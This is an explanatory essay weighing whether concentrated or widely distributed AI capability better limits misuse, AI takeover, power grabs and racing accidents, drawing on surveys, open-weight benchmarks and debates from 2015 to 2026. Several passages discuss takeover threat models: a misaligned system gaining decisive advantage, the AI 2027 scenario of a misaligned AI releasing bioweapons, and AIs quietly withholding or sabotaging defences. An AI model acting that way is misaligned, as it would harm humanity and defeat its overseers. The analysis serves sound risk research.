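# Is Concentrated or Widely Shared AI Capability Safer?

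## What is concentrated or spread, and which dangers are being compared

People who work on AI risk disagree about whether a catastrophe is less likely when a few organisations hold the most capable AI systems or when many do. Suppose a new system can break into an ordinary company's computer network without human help. If five organisations have it, inspectors can visit them all, and a thief or a rogue employee has only five places to take it from. But if one of the five uses it against everyone else, only four others have anything similar to respond with. If five hundred organisations have it, at least one will almost certainly be careless or malicious. But the five hundred may also include hospitals, banks and software firms, using the system to find their own weak spots before attackers do.

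Concentration here means that few actors can build, use or direct the most capable AI systems. Diffusion is the spread of comparable AI capability to many actors. Systems are comparable, even if not equal, when they are close enough in ability that none can reliably defeat the others combined. The capability gap, or lead, is the distance between the strongest system and its rivals, often stated as the number of months the rivals need to catch up. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time.

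### Development, access, computing power and control

People can disagree about whether an industry is concentrated because they mean different things by the word. Matthew Barnett's *Distinguishing ways AI can be “concentrated”* distinguishes three of these meanings. One is concentration of development, which is whether a handful of companies or governments train most of the leading models or many organisations contribute. Barnett suggests measuring this by shares of computing power, revenue or research breakthroughs.

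Another is the provision of AI services, which largely determines who gets access. A single developer could license its model to hundreds of firms, each running it on its own servers for its own customers. Access would then be wide even though only one developer built the model. Access becomes wider still when a developer gives the model away. Krywko (2026) explains in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that a language model is an enormous collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts until the model performs well. Developers of closed models keep those numbers on private servers, and users reach the model only through an app or a programming interface. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

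In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes that once developers release a model's weights, they can no longer monitor its users, ban them or withdraw the model. Someone who has the weights can often undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. AISI also lists benefits for users, who can keep their data private, adapt the model to their own tasks, and rely on a version that no provider can change or discontinue.

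Barnett's remaining category is control, meaning who decides what AI systems do. At one extreme, every major system would obey a single government or person. At the other, billions of users would each direct the systems they rent, or billions of AI agents would each pursue their own objectives. Control can be spread out even where development is concentrated. Barnett judged that this was roughly the situation at the time of writing: development was concentrating and provision was consolidating, but users still decided what most systems worked on.

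Barnett's list leaves out computing power, which should be a separate item because an organisation can have a model without the chips to run a hundred thousand copies of it. Krywko reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling its Kimi K3 model, because demand had overwhelmed its hardware. Moonshot released the weights partly to get round this problem, since firms with more chips could then run K3 themselves. Computing power is scarce in general. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from a research group that tracks AI progress, demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than supply, even though the largest cloud companies have quadrupled their capital spending since the release of GPT-4 in 2023. So if five hundred organisations download a model but five of them own most of the chips, those five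 will still have the advantage in a contest that depends on the number of copies running.

A commenter on Barnett's post doubted that these categories are really separate. The commenter argued that whoever controls development or hosting can cut everyone else off, and would probably do so when AI progress became very fast, so users have control only as long as developers and hosts allow it. Barnett replied that Amazon owns the servers it rents out but lets customers run what they like because it depends on the rental income. Contracts and law could protect AI customers as they protect bank depositors. Barnett conceded, however, that observers could misjudge who was really in control, and that a government might turn out to have held control all along because it could nationalise the industry. The reply holds as long as the company needs its customers more than it needs the machines for itself.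 A developer that could earn or achieve more by using its systems in-house would no longer have this reason to leave customers in control.

### Misuse, takeover, power grabs and racing

Concentration affects at least four dangers, but not all in the same direction. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish autonomous misalignment, harmful human use, organisational failure and competitive deployment, and argue that these need not share causes or call for the same safeguards. For instance, harmful use may begin with a system that works exactly as its makers intended, and better alignment would do little to prevent such use.

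Misuse by outsiders occurs when people outside the organisations that develop AI use it to cause mass harm. For example, a criminal gang might use it to attack a power grid, or a terrorist might seek its help with a biological weapon. Concentration lowers this danger by keeping AI from most of the people who would abuse it, but it also raises the danger because most of the people who would defend against them can't use it either.

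In an AI takeover, AI systems would gain lasting control over humanity against its will. The usual worry is about misaligned systems, which pursue goals that their developers and users did not intend and would reject. Concentration could make a takeover more likely by leaving a misaligned system without comparable rivals. Such a system might have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and resources large enough to achieve complete world domination. Concentration could also make a takeover less likely, because with fewer developers there are fewer chances that one will carelessly build a misaligned system.

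Barnett argues that the fear that powerful AIs will all in effect merge into one agent that seizes the world presupposes that control is already concentrated. If millions of users keep directing AI systems toward different ends, Barnett contends, this merger is less plausible, even if only a few companies develop the models. This argument depends on different tasks keeping the systems' deeper goals different, which is far from obvious when all the systems are copies of one model.

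In a human power grab, a person or small group uses AI to seize illegitimate control of a state or the world. Concentrating AI capability mostly increases the danger of a power grab because it gives a few people a means of coercion that others cannot match, though it also means fewer people could attempt one.

The last danger is accidents caused by racing. Developers who fear that a competitor will overtake them may skip tests and release systems they do not understand. Merging the competitors into one would relieve this pressure, but only reducing their number might not, because two closely matched companies can race as hard as twenty.

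Some bad outcomes fit none of the four neatly. Sienicki and Sienicki define permanent human disempowerment as humanity's lasting loss of both its influence over where civilisation is going and any realistic means of getting that influence back. An AI takeover could cause this, but so could decades of voluntary delegation to machines without any seizure of power.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent attempt to estimate how large these dangers are relative to one another. It reports a Delphi study, in which a panel answers the same questions in several rounds. Between rounds, members see one another's anonymous answers and reasons and may revise their own. Saeri, Graham and colleagues recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them finished all three rounds, held between September and November 2025. Members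 rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

For each risk, every expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm for the period to September 2030. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy and civil rights. The experts did this for two scenarios, one in which governments and companies carried on as before and one in which they made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table shows the average probability of catastrophic harm for the categories closest to the four dangers.

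| Danger | Nearest category in the study | Existing practices continue | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by outsiders | Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| AI takeover | AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Human power grab | Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% |
| Accidents caused by racing | Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

Another category, AI systems with dangerous capabilities, scored 21.5%, falling to 12%. It covers harm from misuse, misalignment and accidents, so it does not fit in any single row.

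The rows match the categories only loosely. "Power centralization" includes unequal distribution of AI's benefits as well as anything resembling a coup, so the 18% figure is not an estimate of the chance of a power grab. "Weapons and cyberattacks" includes state weapons programmes as well as lone criminals. A loss of $100 billion is a much lower threshold than the end of human control over the world. Saeri and colleagues add that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than practised forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. Participants in forecasting tournaments have given figures between 0.01% and 0.35% for 2030, although one tournament set its threshold at 800 million deaths.

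The estimates are more useful for comparing the dangers than for judging the size of each one, and they are similar. The 95% confidence intervals are about 15% to 28% for weapons and cyberattacks, 12% to 25% for power centralization, and 12% to 22% for competitive dynamics. Given these estimates, naming the danger a policy reduces is not enough to defend it, because the danger it increases may be just as large.

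The experts' comments also give reasons both for and against concentration. Many held that the best interventions are preventive and act on the few companies that build general-purpose models. Such interventions are easier when there are fewer companies. But the panel also put power centralization among the five risks that stay above 10% even with mitigations. One member called it "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", reasoning that the organisations developing AI are also the best placed to capture its benefits.

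### Who holds what in late 2026

The very strongest models still come from a few companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all American, keep their best models closed. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes a ranking from 1 September by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, in which closed models took the first four places and open-weight models the next four.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) provides the newest measurement of the gap between open-weight and closed models. Raschka used an index that scores models from different years on one scale, and for each open-weight model found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337, a score an earlier Claude model had reached 93 days before.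 The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Three months is a shorter lead than most American officials and executives had been counting on. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that they had taken comfort in estimates of six to 12 months. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, had put DeepSeek V4, then the most capable Chinese model, about eight months behind the leading American ones. On 16 July 2026, Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model. Moonshot's own tests placed it ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, but behind the newer Claude Fable 5. *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (Shepard, 2026) reports that K3 alarmed investors and prompted talk in Washington of a crackdown on Chinese AI, and that Nvidia, Microsoft and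 other companies responded with a public letter supporting open-weight models. By Raschka's measure, K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out, and K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when it was released in November.

Kimi K3 narrowed the gap, but by less than the drop from eight months to three suggests, because the two figures come from different tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, both before K3 existed. The lag in Raschka's series also rises and falls. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release, and DeepSeek-R1, a later model, was 130 days behind.

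For misuse by outsiders, the relevant measure is the lag in particular dangerous skills, which is longer in hacking. AISI found in July 2026 that the best open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) then jointly tested Kimi K3. In a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5. On 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, while the best models did so on about 20.

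K3 still did better than any earlier open-weight model, and completed the whole network attack in one of its 10 attempts. Its safeguards did not prevent the attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result is stronger evidence of a threat to small and badly protected organisations than to a well-run bank. By October the best open-weight model for hacking was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed it six to seven months behind the best closed models.

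The measured gap in general ability also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests and eight to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so the private figure may be more accurate.

Months are also an awkward unit for comparing ability, because a lead of the same length represents a larger difference when progress is faster. Epoch AI equates the four-month lag of May 2026 with eight points on its capability index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Someone who hears that rivals are "only three months behind" therefore learns little about whether their systems are comparable.

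All of these figures leave out unreleased models. Raschka notes that the laboratories may have reached their published scores earlier in private. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies, who said that both have models far more powerful than any they sell. In one public example, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. The gap between an open-weight model and the strongest existing system is therefore the lag that Raschka measured plus an internal lead that outsiders cannot measure.

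That second gap may become deliberate policy. According to Mills, many employees no longer believe that the strongest internal models can be released safely, and staff are debating whether to keep future ones for internal use. OpenAI told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic responded that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", since the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of the model. If the companies stopped releasing their best models, they could still sell products built with them. But the same few firms would then hold development, access and control, along with the hardware they already own, and Barnett's argument that a host must defer to its paying customers would be much weaker.

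## The case for wide access: many defenders against one attacker

When a few companies keep the strongest models to themselves, everyone else depends on those companies for protection. A hospital with an undiscovered flaw in its software has to hope that one of them finds the flaw, reports it and does not exploit it. Since 2015, some of the most influential people in AI have argued that as many people as possible should have comparable systems, because most people are not attackers and their systems together should be able to stop the few who are.

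### The argument in five premises

Advocates usually make this argument in a sentence or two, but it needs five premises:

1. Attackers will obtain capable AI anyway. They may steal it, build it, or download it from a country with looser rules. If so, keeping AI away from dangerous people is not an option, and the remaining choice is whether their targets have it too.
2. The strongest attacker is only slightly ahead of everyone else. Otherwise extra defenders may add nothing. If an attacker's system exploits a kind of software flaw that no defending system can recognise, a thousand defending systems will miss it just as one would.
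3. Defenders together have more computing power, money and legal authority. This turns rough equality between individual systems into an advantage for the defending side, which can run more copies, pay for repairs and send the police to seize an attacker's servers.
4. Defenders can prepare before the attack. A software firm with a good bug-finding model can repair its product before selling it. If defenders can only respond afterwards, their greater resources may come too late, especially against something nobody can undo, such as the release of a deadly engineered virus.
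5. The defending systems serve different owners, and so do not share the attacker's aim. If the attacker is itself an AI system and the others want what it wants, or gain by joining it, their numbers help the attacker.

If all five premises are true, an attacker faces many prepared opponents of almost equal skill, and wider access makes a catastrophe less likely. Which premises matter most depends on the danger. Banks and hospitals plainly do not share a criminal gang's aims, so the hard part of defending against a gang is preparing in time. Against a misaligned AI system, the size of its lead and the loyalty of the other systems matter much more.

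### OpenAI's founding rationale

OpenAI now keeps its best models closed, but it began as a non-profit committed to spreading AI widely. In a May 2015 email to Elon Musk, included in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Sam Altman wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. Since someone would build it, he argued, it would be good for someone other than Google to do so first and for the technology to belong to the world. Being first would have given OpenAI the same kind of lead that Altman worried Google would have, so the plan only made sense if OpenAI then gave up that lead by sharing the technology.

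*Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI* (Greenspun, 2023) quotes an account of the dinner conversations that led to OpenAI. The founders asked whether a few AI systems controlled by big corporations would be safer than many independent ones. They decided that many competing systems would check one another, much as people work together to stop criminals.

When OpenAI (2015) announced itself on 11 December, its founders wrote that AI should be an extension of individual human wills and that as many people as possible should share in it. Their original wording was slightly more cautious than the version now on the company's website. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the phrase "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", and the press release reposted in Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015) has the same ending. The current page omits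 "safely", which allowed that safety might someday require less sharing.

The journalist Steven Levy asked Altman and Musk whether OpenAI would be empowering a "Dr. Evil" who used its work, in an interview that Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) quotes at length. Altman replied that most humans are good and together contain the bad ones, and that many AIs would probably stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He feared a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or fell into the wrong hands.

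That comparison leaves out the cases in between. Many roughly equal systems may well be safer than one overwhelming system, but in late 2026 a handful of companies lead everyone else by months. Altman doesn't say in his answer how large a lead many weaker systems could overcome.

### Alexander's objection

The *Slate Star Codex* post, which the blogger Scott Alexander published six days after the announcement, attacked OpenAI's plan and argued that the founders were worried about the wrong villain. Alexander replaced Dr. Evil with a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI until confident it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who just wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral has the advantage because skipping the tests is faster. The hope had been that the best researchers would all join Dr. Good and build a lead large enough to leave time for testing.

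Publishing everything destroys that lead. Suppose Dr. Good works out how to build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, but delays switching it on. If the plans are online, Dr. Amoral can download them and switch one on the same day. The least careful person in the world then decides how fast AI advances. Alexander compared this to preventing a nuclear monopoly by sending every household instructions for building a bomb from car parts, when the slightest mistake would destroy half the planet.

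Alexander accepted that openness could help under some conditions. If AI improved slowly and people could easily control it, many groups would have systems of similar ability, and sharing would stop any one of them from gaining too much power. But in a "hard takeoff", AI would go from far below human ability to far above it within weeks or months, leaving little time in which anyone would have an AI to defend themselves with. Alexander also thought that Levy, Altman and Musk were assuming too much when they asked who would *use* a superintelligence, since nobody knew how to make one do what its owner meant. Of the five premises, this objection challenges the one that AI systems serve their owners, and it applies however many owners there are.

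Even in a slow takeoff, Alexander doubted that the world needed OpenAI's remedy. He argued that if a company became, say, a quarter as powerful as the US government, officials would notice and act. The company could avoid this only if its AI became able to defeat the military before anyone reacted, and AI that improved so quickly would bring back all the problems of a hard takeoff. This is a good argument about companies, but it is less reassuring about governments, which might not restrain themselves if they held the best AI.

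Alexander's example of a hard takeoff was an AI that went from being as smart as a cow on 1 January to having proved the Riemann hypothesis by 1 February. Progress since 2015 has been more gradual, and several developers are only months behind the leaders. This is closer to the scenario in which Alexander thought OpenAI's strategy made the most sense, but that could change if AI systems take over most of the research that improves AI.

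OpenAI's research director, Ilya Sutskever, privately accepted much of the objection. In an email that Willison (2024) quotes, he wrote that in a hard takeoff, if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything would help someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to its goal. He wrote that the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and that sharing the science was useful for recruitment in the meantime.

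Sutskever's mention of hardware points to a limit on Alexander's scenario. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard raised the same limit in a public reply, *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2016), which predicted that the first human-level AI would need large-scale computing resources. If so, Dr. Amoral needs a data centre as well as the plans, which rules out most amateurs but not a careless company or government.

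### Open models as a defence: Meta and the 2026 letter

By 2024 Meta, which released the weights of its Llama models, was the most prominent advocate of wide access. TIME reported that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in an open letter that July that if everyone has models of a similar generation, governments and institutions with more computing power can check bad actors who have less.

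This improves on Altman's version by explaining where the defenders' advantage comes from. If a gang and a national cyber agency run the same model, the agency can run thousands of copies for every one of the gang's. But the explanation holds only if models are widely shared and chips are not. That arrangement also favours whoever has the most chips, whether or not they are defending anyone. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, told TIME that large actors are not always benevolent and that authoritarian states would probably use models like Llama to hold on to power. He added that AI-powered cyberattacks and disinformation are far more dangerous to countries with new institutions and few resources than to Silicon Valley. Defenders may have more computing power in total, but a poor country's hospitals cannot count on other defenders to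 share theirs.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made this argument more bluntly in a January 2024 interview with TIME. He said that society could try to keep AI secret and hope that bad people never got it, or open it up so that progress was as fast as possible and bad people always trailed behind. He preferred to open it up and let it be "my good AI against your bad AI". But bad people can download an open model on the same day as everyone else, so openness would keep them behind only if defenders made better use of each release, perhaps because there are more defenders or because they own more chips.

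LeCun compared the good AIs to police and armies. The interviewer pointed out that these have a monopoly on the use of force, which nobody would have in a world of open-source AI. LeCun answered that many Americans own extremely powerful weapons. But police succeed because they have better organisation, more people and the law behind them, not because they are about as well armed as the average criminal. The analogy therefore supports defenders being clearly ahead more than it supports rough equality.

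LeCun also relied on AI systems being weak at the time. He cited a RAND Corporation study finding that they did not make it easier to plan a biological attack, and said they could not invent anything new. The second point is no longer true of systems that prove famous conjectures. LeCun did allow that future systems would be different. Zuckerberg also left himself room to change course. According to Fortune (2025), he told a podcast in 2024 that open release might stop being safe if AI's capabilities changed significantly.

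Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a three-page letter to US policymakers dated 24 July, renewed the argument after the release of Kimi K3. Its signatories admit that nobody can recall a model once its weights are public and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. They also warn that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure", because someone could breach or misuse such a model, or it could fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect.

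The point about comparable ability shows that defenders need access to good models, but it doesn't show that everyone does. A company could give hospitals and software firms a closed model without giving it to criminals. Open weights would also make defenders independent of the supplier, with the privacy and continuity benefits that AISI listed.

A closed model that its owner has kept from defenders is a single point of failure if thieves can steal it, because attackers would then have it and defenders would not. Releasing the weights solves this problem but does not by itself create variety, since ten thousand firms that all download Kimi K3 get the same flaws. Having several models that different developers trained in different ways protects against shared failures.

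The letter also defends distillation, the practice of using one model's outputs to help train another. Its signatories want targeted legal action against unlawful copying instead of broad limits on the technique. Distillation is one way for trailing developers to narrow the lead. The White House had just accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distilling an Anthropic model, according to The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* (2026).

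Twenty-five companies and groups signed at first, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir and Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reported 32 signatories within a day, now including OpenAI. By 3 August there were more than 270, including Google, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). Amazon and Musk's SpaceX also signed. Anthropic did not sign and published its own position instead.

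Most of the early signatories stood to gain from open weights. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) found that none of the first 25 sold access to a closed frontier model and that every model developer among them already published weights. Nvidia profits because firms that run open models on their own machines need to buy chips, whereas Google and Amazon can use chips they designed themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which had not signed, also had an interest in the outcome, since The Next Web observed that all three would benefit from restrictions on Chinese rivals.

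A long list of signatures is weak evidence for the argument when the signers have an interest in it, though that interest doesn't make the argument wrong. Commercial interest explains the later signatures of OpenAI and Google less well, but signing required little of them. The letter asks the government for computing power, shared training resources and restraint in regulation, and commits no company to releasing its best model. According to Fortune, Musk has suggested that rival laboratories review one another's frontier models before release, with government as a last resort. This keeps the 2015 idea of AI developers checking one another, but gives the job to a few large laboratories instead of the public.

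### Buterin's reply to *AI 2027*

The letter is mostly about attackers who use AI as a tool. Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has applied the argument to the harder case of a superintelligence that attacks humanity. He had already set out a general view of technology in a 2023 essay. *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (Nielsen, 2023) describes that view as combining ideas usually thought to conflict, such as slowing down and going faster. Buterin's practical programme, which supporters call d/acc, short for "defensive acceleration", is to speed up the technologies that protect people.

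In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about how superhuman AI might arrive within a few years. In one of its two endings, an American company races to beat China, and a misaligned system called Consensus-1 ends up in control of the world. In mid-2030 the system releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities. They infect almost everyone unnoticed, and then a chemical spray triggers them. Most people die within hours, and drones kill most of the rest.

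In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) expected slower progress than the AI 2027 scenario describes, but his main objection was that the leading AI in it gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves barely improves. Yet in the same scenario, medicine cures cancer and even ageing by 2029. Buterin reasoned that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters.

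This criticism is fair, but it holds only if the second-strongest AI is on humanity's side. When Kokotajlo (2025) shared the essay on the forum LessWrong, in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, the AI researcher Abram Demski replied that the new defences would all come from AI, and that the best AIs in the story are allied. If a defence threatened their plans, they could fail to produce it or produce a poor version.

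Buterin then went through the three main weapons in the story, starting with biology. Better ventilation, filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light might cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of four. Sensors that immediately told people they were infected, so they could isolate, might cut it by a factor of three, and even crude ways of strengthening the immune system by 1.5. Multiplied together, these give a factor of 18. Buterin's overall estimate was 10 to 20 or more, which he thought enough to stop every existing airborne disease, even measles. But each measles case infects about 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so an 18-fold cut would only just stop it and a tenfold cut would not.

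Buterin also proposed constant genetic monitoring of the environment for unfamiliar viruses, which would make it hard for a biological weapon to spread worldwide unnoticed. He argued that a good chance of even partial failure might deter an AI that already held a powerful position and had a lot to lose, though he did not claim that humanity would come through such a war well. His measures do not cover mosquito-sized killer drones or "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's normal molecules, but he thought neither could produce a sudden, clean victory.

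These defences depend on three conditions. Local authorities must run physical security, and the leading AI must not control all of them. That AI must also be unable to hack everyone's defences at once, and it must not control information so completely that nobody wants to build defences. Buterin thought the first condition might or might not hold, depending on whether governments all rely on one supplier or choose systems they develop locally or can inspect.

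Buterin disagreed with the common view that hackers will always find a way in. An attacker who alone has a superhuman bug-finder will find many bugs, but if everyone has one, developers can run it on their own code before release and leave little to find. Some bugs would survive because people's intentions are complicated, or because firms would rather add features than security. He thought neither reason applied to the systems that keep people alive. He cited a decline in bugs per thousand lines of code, but his source was a survey he had an AI tool compile, which is weak support for so large a claim.

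Buterin's better argument was that *AI 2027* should be consistent about how powerful superintelligence is. The scenario has 100 million superintelligent copies thinking at 2,400 times human speed. If even they could not produce secure code, he wrote, then superintelligence would be much less powerful than *AI 2027* assumes. He also wanted more secure hardware, with factories that verify critical chips as they make them. These defenses would protect people only if someone other than the attacker built them in time.

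The remaining weapon is persuasion, since an AI might not have to defeat any defences if it could convince people that the defences were unnecessary or that anyone building them was a criminal. Buterin hoped that a more fragmented internet would make it harder to mislead everyone at once. He also wanted people to have AI on their own devices that was loyal to them and could warn them of manipulation, so that a person facing a superhuman persuader would have a slightly less capable AI to help them. An early example is a Taiwanese app that checks messages on the user's phone. Since universal adoption would take too long, he suggested that protecting the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the important decisions might be enough at first.

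Buterin summed up his preference as "armor the sheep" over "hunt down all the wolves". Hunting wolves means stopping attackers before they act, which tends to require one dominant power with universal surveillance. A hostile AI that took over that apparatus could turn it against the public. Defences such as clean air and secure software would be much less useful to it. Kokotajlo replied on LessWrong that armour is better where it is feasible, but that societies deal with murder by catching murderers because they cannot give everyone body armour.

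In the essay, Buterin supported slowing down superintelligence, perhaps through a treaty on the most advanced hardware, as well as alignment research and rules that make laboratories more transparent. He opposed treating open-source AI as bad in itself, because he thought defence becomes unrealistic when one actor gets far ahead of everyone else. For the same reason, he rejected the idea that well-meaning people should join a leading American laboratory to help it beat China. But he did not support speeding up frontier AI just because it was open, and he called his own arguments speculative. *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) discusses a later version of the programme, called "sanctuary technology", meaning systems that keep people safe without taking away their freedom.

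### The premises most open to challenge

The claim that attackers will get AI anyway is true of any model they can already download, but partly because someone chose to release that model. The claim is less clearly true of the strongest closed models, which an attacker would have to steal. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to the open-weights letter by stressing the danger of cyberattacks and biological attacks.

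Whether the attacker is only slightly ahead depends on who the attacker is. A criminal would be using a downloaded model, which is six or seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, and that helps the defenders. A misaligned system inside a leading company, or an executive there with bad intentions, would start out ahead of everyone. The argument has mostly been about outsiders like Dr. Evil, and it is much weaker against insiders. Kokotajlo fears that even a six-month lead would be too much for defenders, while the researcher Tom Davidson thinks they could survive one because physical infrastructure takes years to build.

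Defenders who can prepare may still not do so. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, asked in the same LessWrong discussion why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared. Defenders have to pay for filters, sensors and secure software before an attack justifies the expense. Wide access to AI makes these defenses cheaper but doesn't ensure that anyone will buy them.

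The assumption that systems with different owners will have different aims may be the weakest of all when the attacker is an AI. Demski pointed out that even thousands of top AI companies would all train their systems with similar methods on similar data. A training fault that turned one system against its owner could then appear in many of the others.

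## The case for restriction: one dangerous holder can be enough

People who favour restriction think each new holder of a powerful AI system adds a chance of disaster, even if that holder is, as advocates of wide access believe, a probable defender. They can agree that most holders would behave well, but they worry about irreversible harms that take only one successful attempt. Even if 499 of 500 holders are responsible, the last could cause such a harm unless the others can stop it.

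### Counting the holders

Suppose each of n holders has a chance p of attempting a catastrophe in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that a single holder makes no attempt that year is 1 − p, so the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one attempt is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p is 1%, five holders have a 4.9% chance of producing at least one attempt in a year, and 500 holders have a 99.3% chance. Nobody knows the real value of p, so these figures only illustrate how quickly small chances add up. Over ten years, the chance for five holders rises to 39.5%, so limiting AI to five holders would probably delay an attempt but wouldn't rule it out.

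This formula does not account for defenders. If they stop each attempt with probability c, a holder's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe falls from p to p(1 − c), and the overall risk becomes 1 − (1 − p(1 − c))^n. The table keeps p at 1%.

| Attempts that defenders stop | Yearly risk with 5 holders | Yearly risk with 500 holders |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 99.3% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 39.4% |
| 99% | 0.05% | 4.9% |
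| 99.9% | 0.005% | 0.5% |

When the risk is small, it is roughly n × p × (1 − c), where n is the number of holders, p is the chance that each one attempts to cause harm, and c is the share of attempts that defenders stop. If the number of holders rises a hundredfold and p stays the same, the share of attempts that succeed must fall about a hundredfold to keep the risk about the same. For example, if defenders stop 90% of attempts when there are five holders, they must stop 99.9% when there are 500.

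The two sides disagree about whether that improvement is realistic. Advocates of wide access expect c to rise with n, because each new holder also helps with defence. Suppose every other holder has an independent 1% chance of stopping any given attempt. Then the yearly risk is 4.7% with five holders, 31% with a hundred, and 3.3% with 500. On these assumptions, very wide access is slightly safer than tight restriction, and intermediate access is much riskier than either.

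That result depends heavily on independence, and firms that all run the same downloaded model would not be independent. People who favour restriction also think that, for some attacks, c depends mostly on physics and biology, and extra defenders barely change it.

One reckless holder can outweigh hundreds of careful ones. If 499 holders each have a 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the total risk that year is 4.9%. Adding one holder with a 50% chance raises it to 52%. Restricting access makes it possible to exclude that holder, but gives whoever decides a great deal of power. If a model's weights are published, no one can be excluded.

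### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives the best-known argument that some technologies are too dangerous for many people to hold. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. Humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom puts this down to luck, since people can't put a drawn ball back.

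Humanity was lucky that a nuclear bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines a world where anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. Governments could ban nuclear physics, but someone would rediscover or leak the secret. They could try to confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide some. Soon somebody would destroy a city out of hatred, for ransom, or just to see what happened.

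Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless humanity leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and the world has no reliable way to solve global problems when vital national interests are at stake. People also have a wide range of motives, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade.

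Bostrom treats the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

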